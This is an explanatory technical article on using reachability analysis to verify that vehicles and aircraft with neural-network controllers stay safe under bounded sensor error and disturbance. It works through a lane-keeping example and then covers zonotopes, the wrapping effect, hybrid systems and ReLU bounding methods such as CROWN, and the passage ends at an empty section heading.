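# Testing whether AI-controlled vehicles and aircraft stay safe under noise and disturbance with reachability analysis

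## What reachability analysis tests

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for computing every state a system could enter over some period, given stated limits on where it starts and on the errors and disturbances that act on it. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. If none of the computed states is a failure, such as a collision or a wheel off the runway, the system is safe over that period, provided the limits hold. Computer scientists and control engineers began the formal study of systems that mix software with physical motion in the early 1990s, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan recount in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Researchers now apply the method to aircraft and cars whose controllers contain neural networks.

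Good behaviour under ideal conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour under noise, because two controllers can perform equally well with perfect information and very differently without it. For example, suppose a car's controller steers it back towards the lane centre by a fixed multiple K of its lateral offset e (in metres) at each step, so that the next offset is (1 − K)e. With K = 0.5, the car closes half the gap at each step. With K = 1.5, it overshoots the centre but also ends up half as far away as before, so without noise or wind, a plot of distance from the centre would look the same for both cars. If the camera misplaces the lane by up to 20 centimetres and there is a little side wind, the worst offset settles at 0.30 m for K = 0.5 and 0.70 m for K = 1.5 (derived below).

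Learned controllers have the same weakness, and it is harder to see. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) cites several studies in which small uncertainties absent during training substantially degraded a learned controller's performance.

### The closed loop and its two kinds of error

Two equations describe the system:

x' = f(x, u, w)

u = π(x + v)

Here x is the current state and x' is the state one step later. The function f models the vehicle, π is the controller (a formula or a neural network), and u is the command it sends. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the state, and the new state affects the next command.

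The disturbance w covers outside influences and model errors that change how the true state evolves, such as wind or a slippery road. The measurement error v is the difference between the true state and what the controller receives. A gust moves an aircraft directly, while a camera error affects its motion only through the command the controller computes from the wrong reading. Perception error is the part of v that comes from a component that infers the state from camera images or lidar (laser range-finding).

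To make this question precise, an engineer has to specify a set X₀ of possible starting states, a set W of allowed disturbances, a set V of allowed measurement errors, a failure set F and a time horizon T. The system is safe if, for every start in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances from W and measurement errors from V, the state stays out of F at every step up to T. As Maler (2014) explains in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, the analyst specifies only which disturbances are possible, not how likely each one is. The bounds on w and v usually come from recorded data, and the rest of the analysis depends on them.

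*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) sets up the problem in nearly this form for neural-network controllers. It assumes that the noises come from unknown distributions with known limits, and it adds a goal set in which the system must end. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lets the unsafe set change from step to step, which is necessary for moving obstacles.

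A proof of this kind makes a system "trustworthy" only in the narrow sense that one stated safety property holds within stated error bounds. The computer scientist Sayan Mitra's work on what he calls perception contracts has the same structure. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), his team first assumed that safety is guaranteed when the vehicle has a perfect rendering of its surroundings, then worked out how much error the perception system introduces, and proved that the vehicle is safe as long as its errors stay within that range. If fog pushes the errors outside the range, the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover passenger comfort, traffic law, or any hazard left out of F.

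### Forward and backward reachable sets

Reachability analysis answers the question directly by moving the whole set of starting states forward in time. The first set is R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ contains every state f(x, π(x + v), w) with x in Rₜ, v in V and w in W. Each Rₜ is a forward reachable set, and the system is safe exactly when no Rₜ up to the horizon overlaps F. Maler compares this with ordinary simulation, which follows one starting state and one disturbance sequence to the end, then repeats with another of the uncountably many combinations. Reachability analysis moves all of them forward together, one step at a time, but each step takes much more computation.

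The calculation can also start from the failure set F and run backward. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which some allowed sequence of errors drives the system into F within the given time, and the system is safe exactly when no starting state lies inside it. With exact sets, the forward and backward calculations must agree. In practice, the backward one is harder for neural-network controllers because a neural network generally has no inverse through which to run a set backward. Most work on these controllers therefore goes forward, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes before combining the two directions. But the backward calculation can succeed where the forward one fails, as it did when Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, certified a simplified ground robot in a collision-avoidance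 scenario.

### The lane-keeping car in full

Return to the car, now with errors. Its offset follows e' = e + u + w with u = −K(e + v), where |v| ≤ 0.2 m and |w| ≤ 0.05 m. Substituting the command gives

e' = (1 − K)e − Kv + w.

Suppose the offset lies somewhere between −r and r. The largest offset one step later comes from choosing e, v and w so that all three terms push the same way, so the half-width of the reachable interval obeys

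r' = |1 − K| r + 0.2K + 0.05.

For K = 0.5 this is r' = 0.5r + 0.15, which converges to 0.30 m. For K = 1.5 it is r' = 0.5r + 0.35, which converges to 0.70 m. The effect of the starting offset halves at each step for both cars, but the higher gain feeds three times as much of the camera's error into the steering. The errors leave a band around the centre that never disappears. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) sets the same kind of target for a docking spacecraft, which must converge to a region around the docking point. The disturbance determines the size of this region, which shrinks to the docking point itself when the model is exact.

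Now let the K = 0.5 car start within 0.10 m of the centre, and count any offset beyond 0.25 m as a failure. The half-widths after one, two and three steps are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.275 m, so the third step breaks the margin. Because the sets are exact in this small example, there must be a run that reaches the edge. It starts at +0.10 m with v = −0.20 and w = +0.05 at every step:

| Step | True offset (m) | Camera reading (m) | Steering (m) | Disturbance (m) | New offset (m) |
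|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.100 | +0.050 | +0.05 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.05 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.250 | +0.050 | −0.025 | +0.05 | 0.275 |

There is nothing exotic about this sequence. A camera mounted slightly askew and a steady crosswind would produce it.

The backward calculation gives the same result. One step before failure, offsets beyond 0.20 m are dangerous, since 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.25. Two steps before, offsets beyond 0.10 m are dangerous. Three steps before, every offset is dangerous, because even a centred car can drift to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.2625 m, which is past the 0.25 m limit.

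In the worst sequence for K = 1.5, the errors instead change sign at every step, so the car weaves across the centre with growing swings. Under a constant camera bias and a constant wind, this car settles about 0.23 m from the centre, compared with 0.30 m for the gentler controller, so an engineer who tested only steady errors would wrongly choose this controller.

The same formula shows two ways to repair the design. Cutting the camera's error bound from 0.20 to 0.15 m lowers the K = 0.5 limit to exactly 0.25 m. Keeping the camera and setting K = 1 gives the same limit, and every other gain with that camera gives a higher one. A small change in the error bound can also decide whether a real controller is safe. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analysed a controller that steers a taxiing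 aircraft by camera. They proved it safe with error bounds wide enough to cover 99.68 percent of the recorded errors, but found it unsafe when the bounds covered 99.7 percent. Controllers with some other gains stayed safe at 99.7 percent, but one with a high gain on lateral position over-corrected, much as the car does at K = 1.5, and left the runway.

### Soundness and the three verdicts

The lane-keeping car is easy to analyze because it involves only one number and a linear rule. For nonlinear motion and neural-network controllers, exact reachable sets are generally intractable to compute. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that for all but the simplest systems that switch between modes, the reachability problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly states that cannot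 occur. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the aim as a set that takes little computation to obtain but is guaranteed to contain every successor state.

If the larger set does not overlap F, neither does the true one, and the system is safe. A method with this property is called sound, meaning it never reports an unsafe system as safe, provided its model and error bounds hold. If the larger set does overlap F, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that cannot occur.

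The lane-keeping car shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an analyst bounds the offset and the steering command separately and then adds the bounds, ignoring the fact that the car steers right only when the camera places it on the left. For K = 0.5 the half-width then follows r' = 1.5r + 0.15, and it grows from 0.10 m to 0.30, 0.60 and 1.05 m. This calculation is sound, but its bound exceeds the 0.35 m margin at the second step, even though the exact calculation proves that the car stays within the margin for ever. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for a version of this shortcut, which assumed that the controller could issue its extreme commands from every state.

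The analysis can therefore give three verdicts. "Verified" means that the over-approximation contains no failure states. "Falsified" means that someone has found a concrete run that ends in failure. "Unknown" means that neither has been shown. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition in which all three verdicts occur. CORA, a tool co-developed at the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of 23 problem instances (one of them only for a reduced set of starts), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. To falsify an instance, CORA first looks for a failing simulation and then recomputes that run with reachable sets, because the simulation itself has numerical error.

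Two of its results show how to read the verdicts. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the system when the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same software, it falsified the system when the pilot chose the worst acceleration. In a spacecraft-docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew so much over time that the verdict was unknown, which reflects the calculation more than the spacecraft's behaviour.

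### Why random testing misses such failures

Random trials are unlikely to find the failure in the table if v and w are independent from step to step and uniform within their bounds. The variance of each step's combined error is then (0.5² × 0.2² + 0.05²)/3, or about 0.0042. Dividing by 1 − 0.5² gives the long-run variance of the offset, whose standard deviation is about 0.075 m. The 0.25 m margin is more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the tails are thinner than those of a bell curve because the offset can never pass 0.30 m. The car is beyond the margin at roughly two steps in a million, so a test of 10,000 steps has at most about a 2 percent chance of including such a step.

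The figure of two in a million depends on the errors being independent. If they are, it is fair to call the result fine and the worst case too pessimistic. But if the camera has a constant bias of 0.20 m and only the wind is random, the same car is outside its margin at about 7 percent of steps. Both cases stay within the same error bounds, so the reachable set covers both. The frequency found in random tests depends on how the errors are assumed to behave within those bounds, and the tester may not have noticed making that assumption.

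Random simulations also miss unsafe behaviour in larger systems. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with four modes, and only 6 reached one particular mode. They also report that in some more realistic systems, nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Lin and colleagues tested a planetary rover's controller with 10,000 random runs from each starting state on a grid and still missed many unsafe states. Their estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so a stable estimate doesn't show that the search is complete.

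Testers can do better than drawing disturbances at random by searching for ones that make the system fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues call this directed search falsification in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, and distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes such a search on cruise-control and lane-keeping software, including Comma AI's open-source driving package. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that falsification has had more success in industry than verification. It needs no over-approximation, and it produces a failure that an engineer can replay. However, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

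### A single input versus the whole loop

Much of the research on verifying neural networks addresses the easier, open-loop problem of whether a slight change to a single input changes the network's output. For an image classifier, this means checking that every image within a small distance of a given one receives the same label. There is a separate competition for such problems, and Sasaki and colleagues describe their own competition, on closed-loop behaviour, as its complement.

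Testing the network alone (open loop) does not show whether the vehicle it controls stays safe (closed loop). If K = 0 in the lane-keeping car, the steering never responds to the camera. No perturbation of the input can change its output, yet the car drifts out of its lane at up to 5 centimetres a step. With K = 0.5, a 0.20 m camera error changes a single command by only 0.10 m, but the offset can build up to 0.30 m because each error acts on a state that earlier errors have already shifted. Everett points out that because the network's outputs influence its next inputs, any looseness in the computed bounds also compounds over time.

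In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied 72 kinds of camera and lidar corruption, including rain, glare, blur and missing laser returns. They applied them to recorded data and to the live sensor streams of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along an urban street. Some corruptions that barely affected the driving software's outputs on recorded data caused lane departures or collisions on the road, while others that badly degraded those outputs had little visible effect on the driving.

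## Propagating sets of states through a model

For a linear model, one step of the forward calculation takes two operations. Write the closed loop as x' = Ax + w, where the state x is a list of n numbers and the matrix A combines the vehicle's own motion with the controller's response to it. Multiplying every state in Rₜ by A gives the set ARₜ, which is where the vehicle could be without any disturbance. Any w in W can then shift any of those states, so the analyst combines the two sets with a Minkowski sum, which contains every total of one element from each:

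P ⊕ Q = {p + q : p in P, q in Q}

The next reachable set is Rₜ₊₁ = ARₜ ⊕ W. The analyst checks whether it overlaps the failure set F, then repeats the step up to the horizon T. Measurement error adds one more set to the sum. For the lane-keeping car with K = 0.5 and a start within 0.10 m of the centre, the first step is

[−0.05, 0.05] ⊕ [−0.10, 0.10] ⊕ [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.20, 0.20],

where the three intervals come from the halved offset, the camera error and the wind.

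### Zonotopes

A computer cannot list the uncountably many states in a set, so it needs a shape that a few numbers can describe. Many tools use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators:

Z = {c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1}

In the plane, two generators span a parallelogram, and each additional generator in a new direction adds a pair of parallel sides. The shape is always symmetric about c.

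Both operations are simple with this description. To multiply a zonotope by A, the software multiplies the centre and each generator by A. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Neither operation introduces any error, because the same factors αᵢ still give exactly the right points. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that polytopes, which can have any flat-sided convex shape, take much more computation to add. A box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners but only 20 generators.

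The safety check is also short. Suppose F contains every state with ℓ·x ≥ b, such as every lateral offset of at least 0.35 m. The largest value of ℓ·x on the zonotope is

ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·gₚ|,

because each factor can take whichever sign pushes towards the limit. If this number is below b, the zonotope does not touch F.

### Lost dependence

A Minkowski sum adds every element of one set to every element of the other. This is right for a state and a gust, since any allowed gust can occur in any state. It is too pessimistic for two quantities that depend on each other, such as the car's offset and the steering command that responds to it.

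Zonotopes avoid this mistake by giving both quantities the same factor. In the lane-keeping car, let the offset be e = 0.10α₁, the camera error v = 0.20α₂ and the wind w = 0.05α₃. The steering command is then

u = −0.5(e + v) = −0.05α₁ − 0.10α₂,

and the next offset is

e' = e + u + w = 0.05α₁ − 0.10α₂ + 0.05α₃,

which lies within 0.20 m of the centre. Half of the original offset has cancelled, because α₁ appears in e and u with opposite signs.

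Separate intervals lose this cancellation. They record only that e is within 0.10 m, u within 0.15 m and w within 0.05 m, and these limits add up to 0.30 m. Adding the limits at every step gives the shortcut r' = 1.5r + 0.15, which raised the earlier false alarm against a 0.35 m margin. Improving the camera or the controller would not correct the source of that alarm, which is the use of separate intervals.

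### What each kind of set keeps and loses

No shape handles every operation both exactly and cheaply. The comparison below draws on Althoff and colleagues.

| Set | Description | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (box) | A lower and an upper limit for each variable | Separate limits; exact sums and intersections | Dependence between variables; tilt after a rotation |
| Ellipsoid | A centre and a matrix | Tilt; exact linear maps | Exact sums and intersections |
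| Polytope | A list of flat faces or of corners | Any flat-sided convex shape | Speed, especially for sums in many dimensions |
| Zonotope | A centre and a list of generators | Linear dependence; exact linear maps and sums | Asymmetry; exact intersections |
| Polynomial zonotope | A zonotope whose factors may be multiplied together | Curved shapes; nonlinear dependence | Exact intersections; some speed |
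| Taylor model | A polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error | Curved shapes; dependence on the starting state | Dependence of whatever goes into the interval |

Althoff and colleagues note that polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models can describe the same sets, although many operations are more awkward on Taylor models. They also describe constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations that the factors must satisfy. These can represent any bounded polytope and allow exact intersections, but they take more computation. Intersections matter mostly for systems that switch between modes.

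### The wrapping effect

Boxes also grow more than the sets they enclose when the motion rotates the set, as it does when a vehicle oscillates around its target. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through a classical example by Ramon Moore, in which a square with sides of 0.1 circles the origin without changing shape. After a turn of 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the software keeps only that box, the next turn enlarges it by √2 again. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, with sides of 1.6.

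Shorter time steps make this worse, although they usually reduce numerical error. A turn through an angle θ multiplies the width of the box by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Over a full circle, 360 turns of one degree multiply the width by about 480, and this factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink.

Wrapping can even make a stable system look unstable. Suppose each 45-degree turn also shrinks the square by 10 percent. The true set spirals towards the origin, but the box grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, at every step. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general rule. The true states converge if the spectral radius of A, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Whether the interval boxes converge depends instead on the spectral radius of |A|, the matrix with its minus signs removed, which may be above 1 even when that of A is below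 1.

One remedy, proposed by Lohner, is to store the box in coordinates that rotate with the motion. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) describes this method as among the most used and efficient. Zonotopes do not need rotating coordinates, because multiplying their generators by a rotation matrix rotates them exactly.

However, wrapping returns when software has to shorten a zonotope's list of generators. In the lane-keeping car, each step adds one generator for the camera and one for the wind, so there are three after one step and five after two. Because the list keeps growing, the total work over N steps grows with N². Tools therefore use order reduction, which replaces the list with a shorter one whose zonotope still contains the original. This adds no error for the lane-keeping car, since its generators all lie along one line. In two or more dimensions,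 putting a box around the surplus generators discards their directions, and the next rotation enlarges the result just as it enlarged Moore's square. Althoff and colleagues point out that with repeated reduction, taking more, shorter steps no longer guarantees a smaller error.

For a linear system whose matrix A never changes, rearranging the sum avoids the problem. After k steps the reachable set is

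AᵏX₀ ⊕ W ⊕ AW ⊕ … ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹W.

The software can carry AᵏX₀ and AᵏW forward separately, each with a fixed number of generators, and add the disturbance terms to a running total. It never multiplies that total by A, so the error from simplifying the total cannot compound. This method does not work for a nonlinear system, which needs a new matrix at every step, so the analyst has to choose a good reduction instead.

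Existing methods either enclose the surplus generators in a box or absorb them by lengthening some of the others. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) introduces an algorithm that estimates, for each surplus generator, which option will enlarge the set less after the next linear map. In tests on eleven nonlinear scenarios with four limits on the number of generators, it gave tighter final sets than the best of four standard methods in almost all cases and took about 10 percent more computing time on average. It also ran about five times faster than the quickest of three controllers that plan reductions ahead, and matched or beat them in many scenarios. Its results were worse on two groups of benchmarks, ROBE and JET, which the team attributes to poor predictions of the next map. All of these reductions are sound, so a bad choice can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false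 one.

### Nonlinear motion

When the model f is nonlinear, no single matrix describes a step. The usual approach is to replace f near some state x* with its tangent, and then to add a set L that covers the tangent's error:

f(x) ∈ f(x*) + A(x − x*) ⊕ L, for every x in Rₜ

Here A contains the slopes of f at x*. The analyst uses the second derivatives of f over the current set Rₜ to compute a bound L on the error, then treats L as one more disturbance. The result is sound because L covers the error at every state in Rₜ, including those far from x*.

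The size of L depends strongly on the size of the set. For example, a car that travels 2 m per step at an angle of ψ radians to its lane moves sideways by 2 sin ψ metres. The tangent at ψ = 0 gives 2ψ, which is wrong by at most |ψ|³/3. If ψ is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of zero, the error is at most about 0.3 mm. If the range is five times as wide, 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), the bound is 125 times as large, about 42 mm. A wide set therefore needs a large L, which can make the next set wider still. Because of this feedback, the computed sets sometimes grow very rapidly even though the vehicle itself behaves well.

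Ordinary zonotopes also lose the dependence between linear and nonlinear terms in the same variable. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) gives an example in which one step produces the expression 0.368α + 0.632α², with α between −1 and 1. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent α², so it replaces the square with an independent factor between 0 and 1, which gives the interval [−0.368, 1]. A polynomial zonotope keeps α² linked to α and gives the exact range, [−0.054, 1].

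Polynomial zonotopes were much faster than ordinary zonotopes on a model of a car's drivetrain with 11 state variables. The task was to prove that the engine torque stays above a set level after the first 1.5 seconds of a hard acceleration. The proof took 15 seconds with polynomial zonotopes and 221 seconds with ordinary zonotopes, because the ordinary zonotopes were so loose that the software had to divide them into pieces. Without that division, the property could not be proved with ordinary zonotopes.

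Most nonlinear tools use Taylor polynomials, which match a function very closely at one point. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replace them with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole set. They test this on the sigmoid, a smooth switch from 0 to 1 that is common in neural networks and in controllers that blend between modes. Between −4 and 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 has a maximum error of 3.46, compared with 0.00044 for the Chebyshev polynomial. Raising the degree makes the Taylor polynomial worse, because its series converges only within a distance of π from the centre, and 4 is beyond that.

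The gain in a closed loop is much smaller. At degree 4, Xie and Alanwar could certify starting sets 1.05 to 1.67 times as wide for systems with neural-network controllers, with the smallest gain on a cruise-control benchmark. The two methods gave identical results on polynomial dynamics. A modest gain can still change the verdict. On an oscillator whose damping varies with position, the Taylor sets blew up at step 17 of 100, leaving the verdict unknown, while the Chebyshev sets proved the property over all 100 steps.

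### Motion between samples

A calculation that checks only the sampling instants can miss a collision between them. A car at 30 m/s covers 15 m in half a second, which is far enough to be short of a crossing vehicle at one instant and past it at the next. The analyst therefore needs a set of reachable states for each whole time interval.

For a linear system, Althoff and colleagues build the first of these sets from the starting set and its image one step later. They take the convex hull of the two, the smallest convex set that contains both, and enlarge it to allow for disturbances and the curve of the path. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car's path over those 15 m bulges about 0.28 m from the straight line between its endpoints. Halving the time step cuts this to 0.07 m. The software then carries the enlarged set forward one step at a time, and the union of the results covers all times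 up to the horizon. Without order reduction, the total error shrinks in proportion to the time step.

In nonlinear systems, the error bound L has to hold over the whole interval, so it depends on the reachable set for that interval, which itself depends on L. Kochdumper and Althoff's software starts with a guess, made by enlarging the previous step's error set. It uses the guess to compute the reachable set, then computes the errors possible within that set. If these errors fit inside the guess, both sets are valid. Otherwise, the software enlarges the guess and tries again. It needed one to three attempts in their benchmarks. Tools based on Taylor models use a similar test to find the interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

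Some published proofs do not cover motion between sampling instants. Xie and Alanwar certify a discretised model only at those instants, and they state what an analyst would have to add to cover continuous motion.

### Splitting the set

If a set is too wide to propagate tightly, the analyst can split it into pieces, propagate each piece and take the union of the results. This remains sound as long as the pieces cover the original set.

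In the lane-keeping example, the timing of the cuts matters. If the analyst cuts only the starting set, even into pieces that are practically points, the crude recurrence r' = 1.5r + 0.15 still takes the half-width of the piece at the lane centre from 0 to 0.15 m and then to 0.375 m, which breaks the 0.35 m margin at the second step. The errors widen the piece in the first step, and the crude calculation then enlarges it further. If the analyst instead cuts the whole set into pieces 2 cm wide before every step, the steering depends on the centre of each piece. This restores most of the cancellation, and the half-width of the whole set follows r' = 0.5r + 0.16. It settles at 0.32 m, which is inside the margin and close to the exact limit of 0.30 m.

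This takes 32 pieces for a system with one state variable. Cutting four variables equally finely would take 32⁴ pieces, or about a million. Even a single cut in each of the drivetrain's 11 dimensions gives 2,048 pieces. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, so tools try to cut only where it helps.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) divide sets of states into boxes to analyze neural-network controllers in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Their software starts each control step with a trial run to estimate how wide each box will be at the end of the step. If a box would exceed a chosen width, the software returns to the start of the step and divides that box. On one benchmark, this improved accuracy by 33 percent in a quarter of the time the best existing partitioning methods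 needed.

### Switching between modes

Many vehicles switch between modes, each with its own equations of motion. Engineers describe such a system as a hybrid automaton, in which a guard set marks the states where the system may change mode and a reset rule gives the state immediately after the change. For example, the spacecraft-docking benchmark that Kochdumper and Althoff used has three modes: approach, rendezvous attempt and abort.

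The software propagates the set within one mode, intersects it with the guard, applies the reset rule and continues in the new mode. The intersection is the hard part. The intersection of a zonotope with the guard is usually not a zonotope, so the software has to enclose it in a larger one. The sets for several successive time intervals also usually touch the guard, and each starts a new branch. If ten sets touch the guard at every change of mode, three changes produce 1,000 branches. Tools limit the number of branches by merging them into one set, but the merged set is larger, which brings back the wrapping effect.

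Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025) designed a type of set for this problem in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*. It combines the curved shapes of polynomial zonotopes with generators that differ between modes, so a single set can describe the states in several modes. They report tighter sets and better computational efficiency in their experiments.

A reachability tool and a simulator can also give different results for the same model, because most simulators change mode as soon as the state enters the guard, whereas most reachability tools allow the system to stay in the old mode for as long as that mode's rules permit. The computed set may therefore contain states reached through late mode changes that no simulation would show. An analyst who finds a failure in such a set should check whether the real system could delay the change.

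### What no algorithm can decide

Switching alone can make reachability undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system reaches a given state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli for systems with three or more state variables that move at a constant velocity within each region of the state space and change velocity only at the boundaries. Reachability is also undecidable for nonlinear systems without switching. Researchers have found classes of hybrid systems for which it is decidable, but real systems often violate the restrictions these classes place on the equations and mode changes.

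These results rule out a program that always returns a correct yes or no, but not one that may also return "unknown", such as a program that computes an over-approximation. For a system with one mode, a horizon T and a time step τ, the program computes T/τ steps, each of which is a finite calculation. For a hybrid system, the analyst also limits the number of mode changes, because some models can switch infinitely often in a finite time. The program then always stops, but undecidability leaves some cases unknown.

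A finite calculation can sometimes prove safety for all time. If the set of states after one step lies inside the starting set, every later set does too. For the lane-keeping car with K = 0.5, a set with a half-width of 0.30 m has a half-width of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.30 m after one step, so a car that starts within 0.30 m of the centre stays within that band as long as the error bounds hold.

The system size that tools can handle depends mainly on the type of equations. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, set propagation works with more than a billion state variables for linear systems, hundreds for linear systems that switch, and tens for nonlinear systems. They consider the methods for linear switching systems mature, but not those for nonlinear ones. The speed and error of Flow*, their tool for nonlinear systems, vary vastly with the time step, the polynomial degree and the rule for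 merging sets. An expert may therefore change a result from "unknown" to "verified" by adjusting these settings, without changing the vehicle or its error bounds.

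## Adding a neural-network controller

When the controller is a neural network, each step of the forward calculation has an extra stage. The software uses the network to compute the set of possible commands from the set of possible sensor readings, then passes states and commands together through the vehicle model.

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to each sum. The most common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Zonotopes can represent the results of the multiplication and addition exactly, so all of the error comes from the activations.

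A ReLU has two straight pieces, which meet at zero. In a network with n ReLUs, each could be on either side of zero, so there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest input change that alters a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a network with 300 units. Most tools therefore replace each ReLU with simpler bounds.

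### Bounds on one ReLU unit

If a unit's input z can only be positive, its output is exactly z, and if z can only be negative, the output is exactly 0. If z can be either, as when it lies between −1 and 2, the unit is called "unstable", and the software needs one line above the bent graph and one below it.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (−1, 0) and (2, 2). Its slope is 2/3, so

max(0, z) ≤ (2/3)z + 2/3.

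This holds across the whole range because the graph bends upwards, so it never rises above the straight line between its ends. For a range from l to u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1:

max(0, z) ≥ αz.

αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative, so every choice of α is sound. The choice does affect tightness, since the area between the two lines is 3 − 1.5α, which falls from 3 at α = 0 to 1.5 at α = 1. A smaller area doesn't guarantee a better final bound, because the final bound also depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

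### From one unit to a whole network

CROWN, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues introduced, combines these lines by working backward from the output. In the last layer, the output is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. To bound it from above, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The software repeats the substitution, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain:

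output ≤ a·y + c,

where y is the list of inputs, a is a list of slopes and c is a constant. If each input yᵢ lies within εᵢ of a central value, the largest possible value of this expression is its value at the centre plus the sum of |aᵢ|εᵢ. A second pass with the roles of the lines swapped gives the lower bound.

Each line depends on the range of its unit's input, so the software first runs the same procedure on the earlier layers to find those ranges. The procedure keeps one linear expression throughout, so the effects of an input that reaches the output by several routes can cancel. This cancellation is lost if each layer passes only intervals to the next. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid by using straight lines above and below the curve.

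Zonotope methods instead work forward through the network and give the upper and lower lines the same slope. In the example, the output lies between (2/3)z and (2/3)z + 2/3, which the zonotope stores as (2/3)z + 1/3 plus a new generator of length 1/3. The band has an area of 2 and includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

Star sets can exclude that impossible part. A star set is like a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy linear inequalities. The approximate star method adds one new factor for the unit's output and requires it to be at least 0, at least z, and at most (2/3)z + 2/3. These limits enclose a triangle with an area of 1. The exact star method splits the set at z = 0 and keeps both pieces, which introduces no error but can double the number of sets at every unstable unit.

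Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, compared these methods on 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, analysing the networks alone without modelling the aircraft. For one safety property, zonotopes proved 2 networks safe in a total of 3 seconds, and approximate stars proved 29 safe in 52 seconds. Exact stars took 1,371 seconds and determined whether each of the 45 was safe. The NNV tool still offers both star methods. It has since added a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

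### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to prove a property, the software can split the problem at an unstable unit into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z < 0. The unit is exactly linear in each case. The software bounds both cases, discards any it can prove safe, and splits the rest again. This method, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer eventually for a ReLU network, because a network with no unstable units is linear, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

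Plain CROWN makes poor use of a split. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, give the example of two inputs x and y between −1 and 1. CROWN can bound x + y between −2 and 2, but it cannot use a split elsewhere that requires x − y ≥ 0. To bound a quantity f from below in the case z ≥ 0, their method subtracts βz from f, where β ≥ 0. Since βz cannot be negative in that case, the minimum of f − βz over the whole input set is a valid lower bound on f. The software then adjusts α and β by gradient ascent, taking small steps that each improve the bound. It can stop at any time, since every allowed value gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues report that this was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with standard linear-programming solvers.

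### Joining the network to the vehicle

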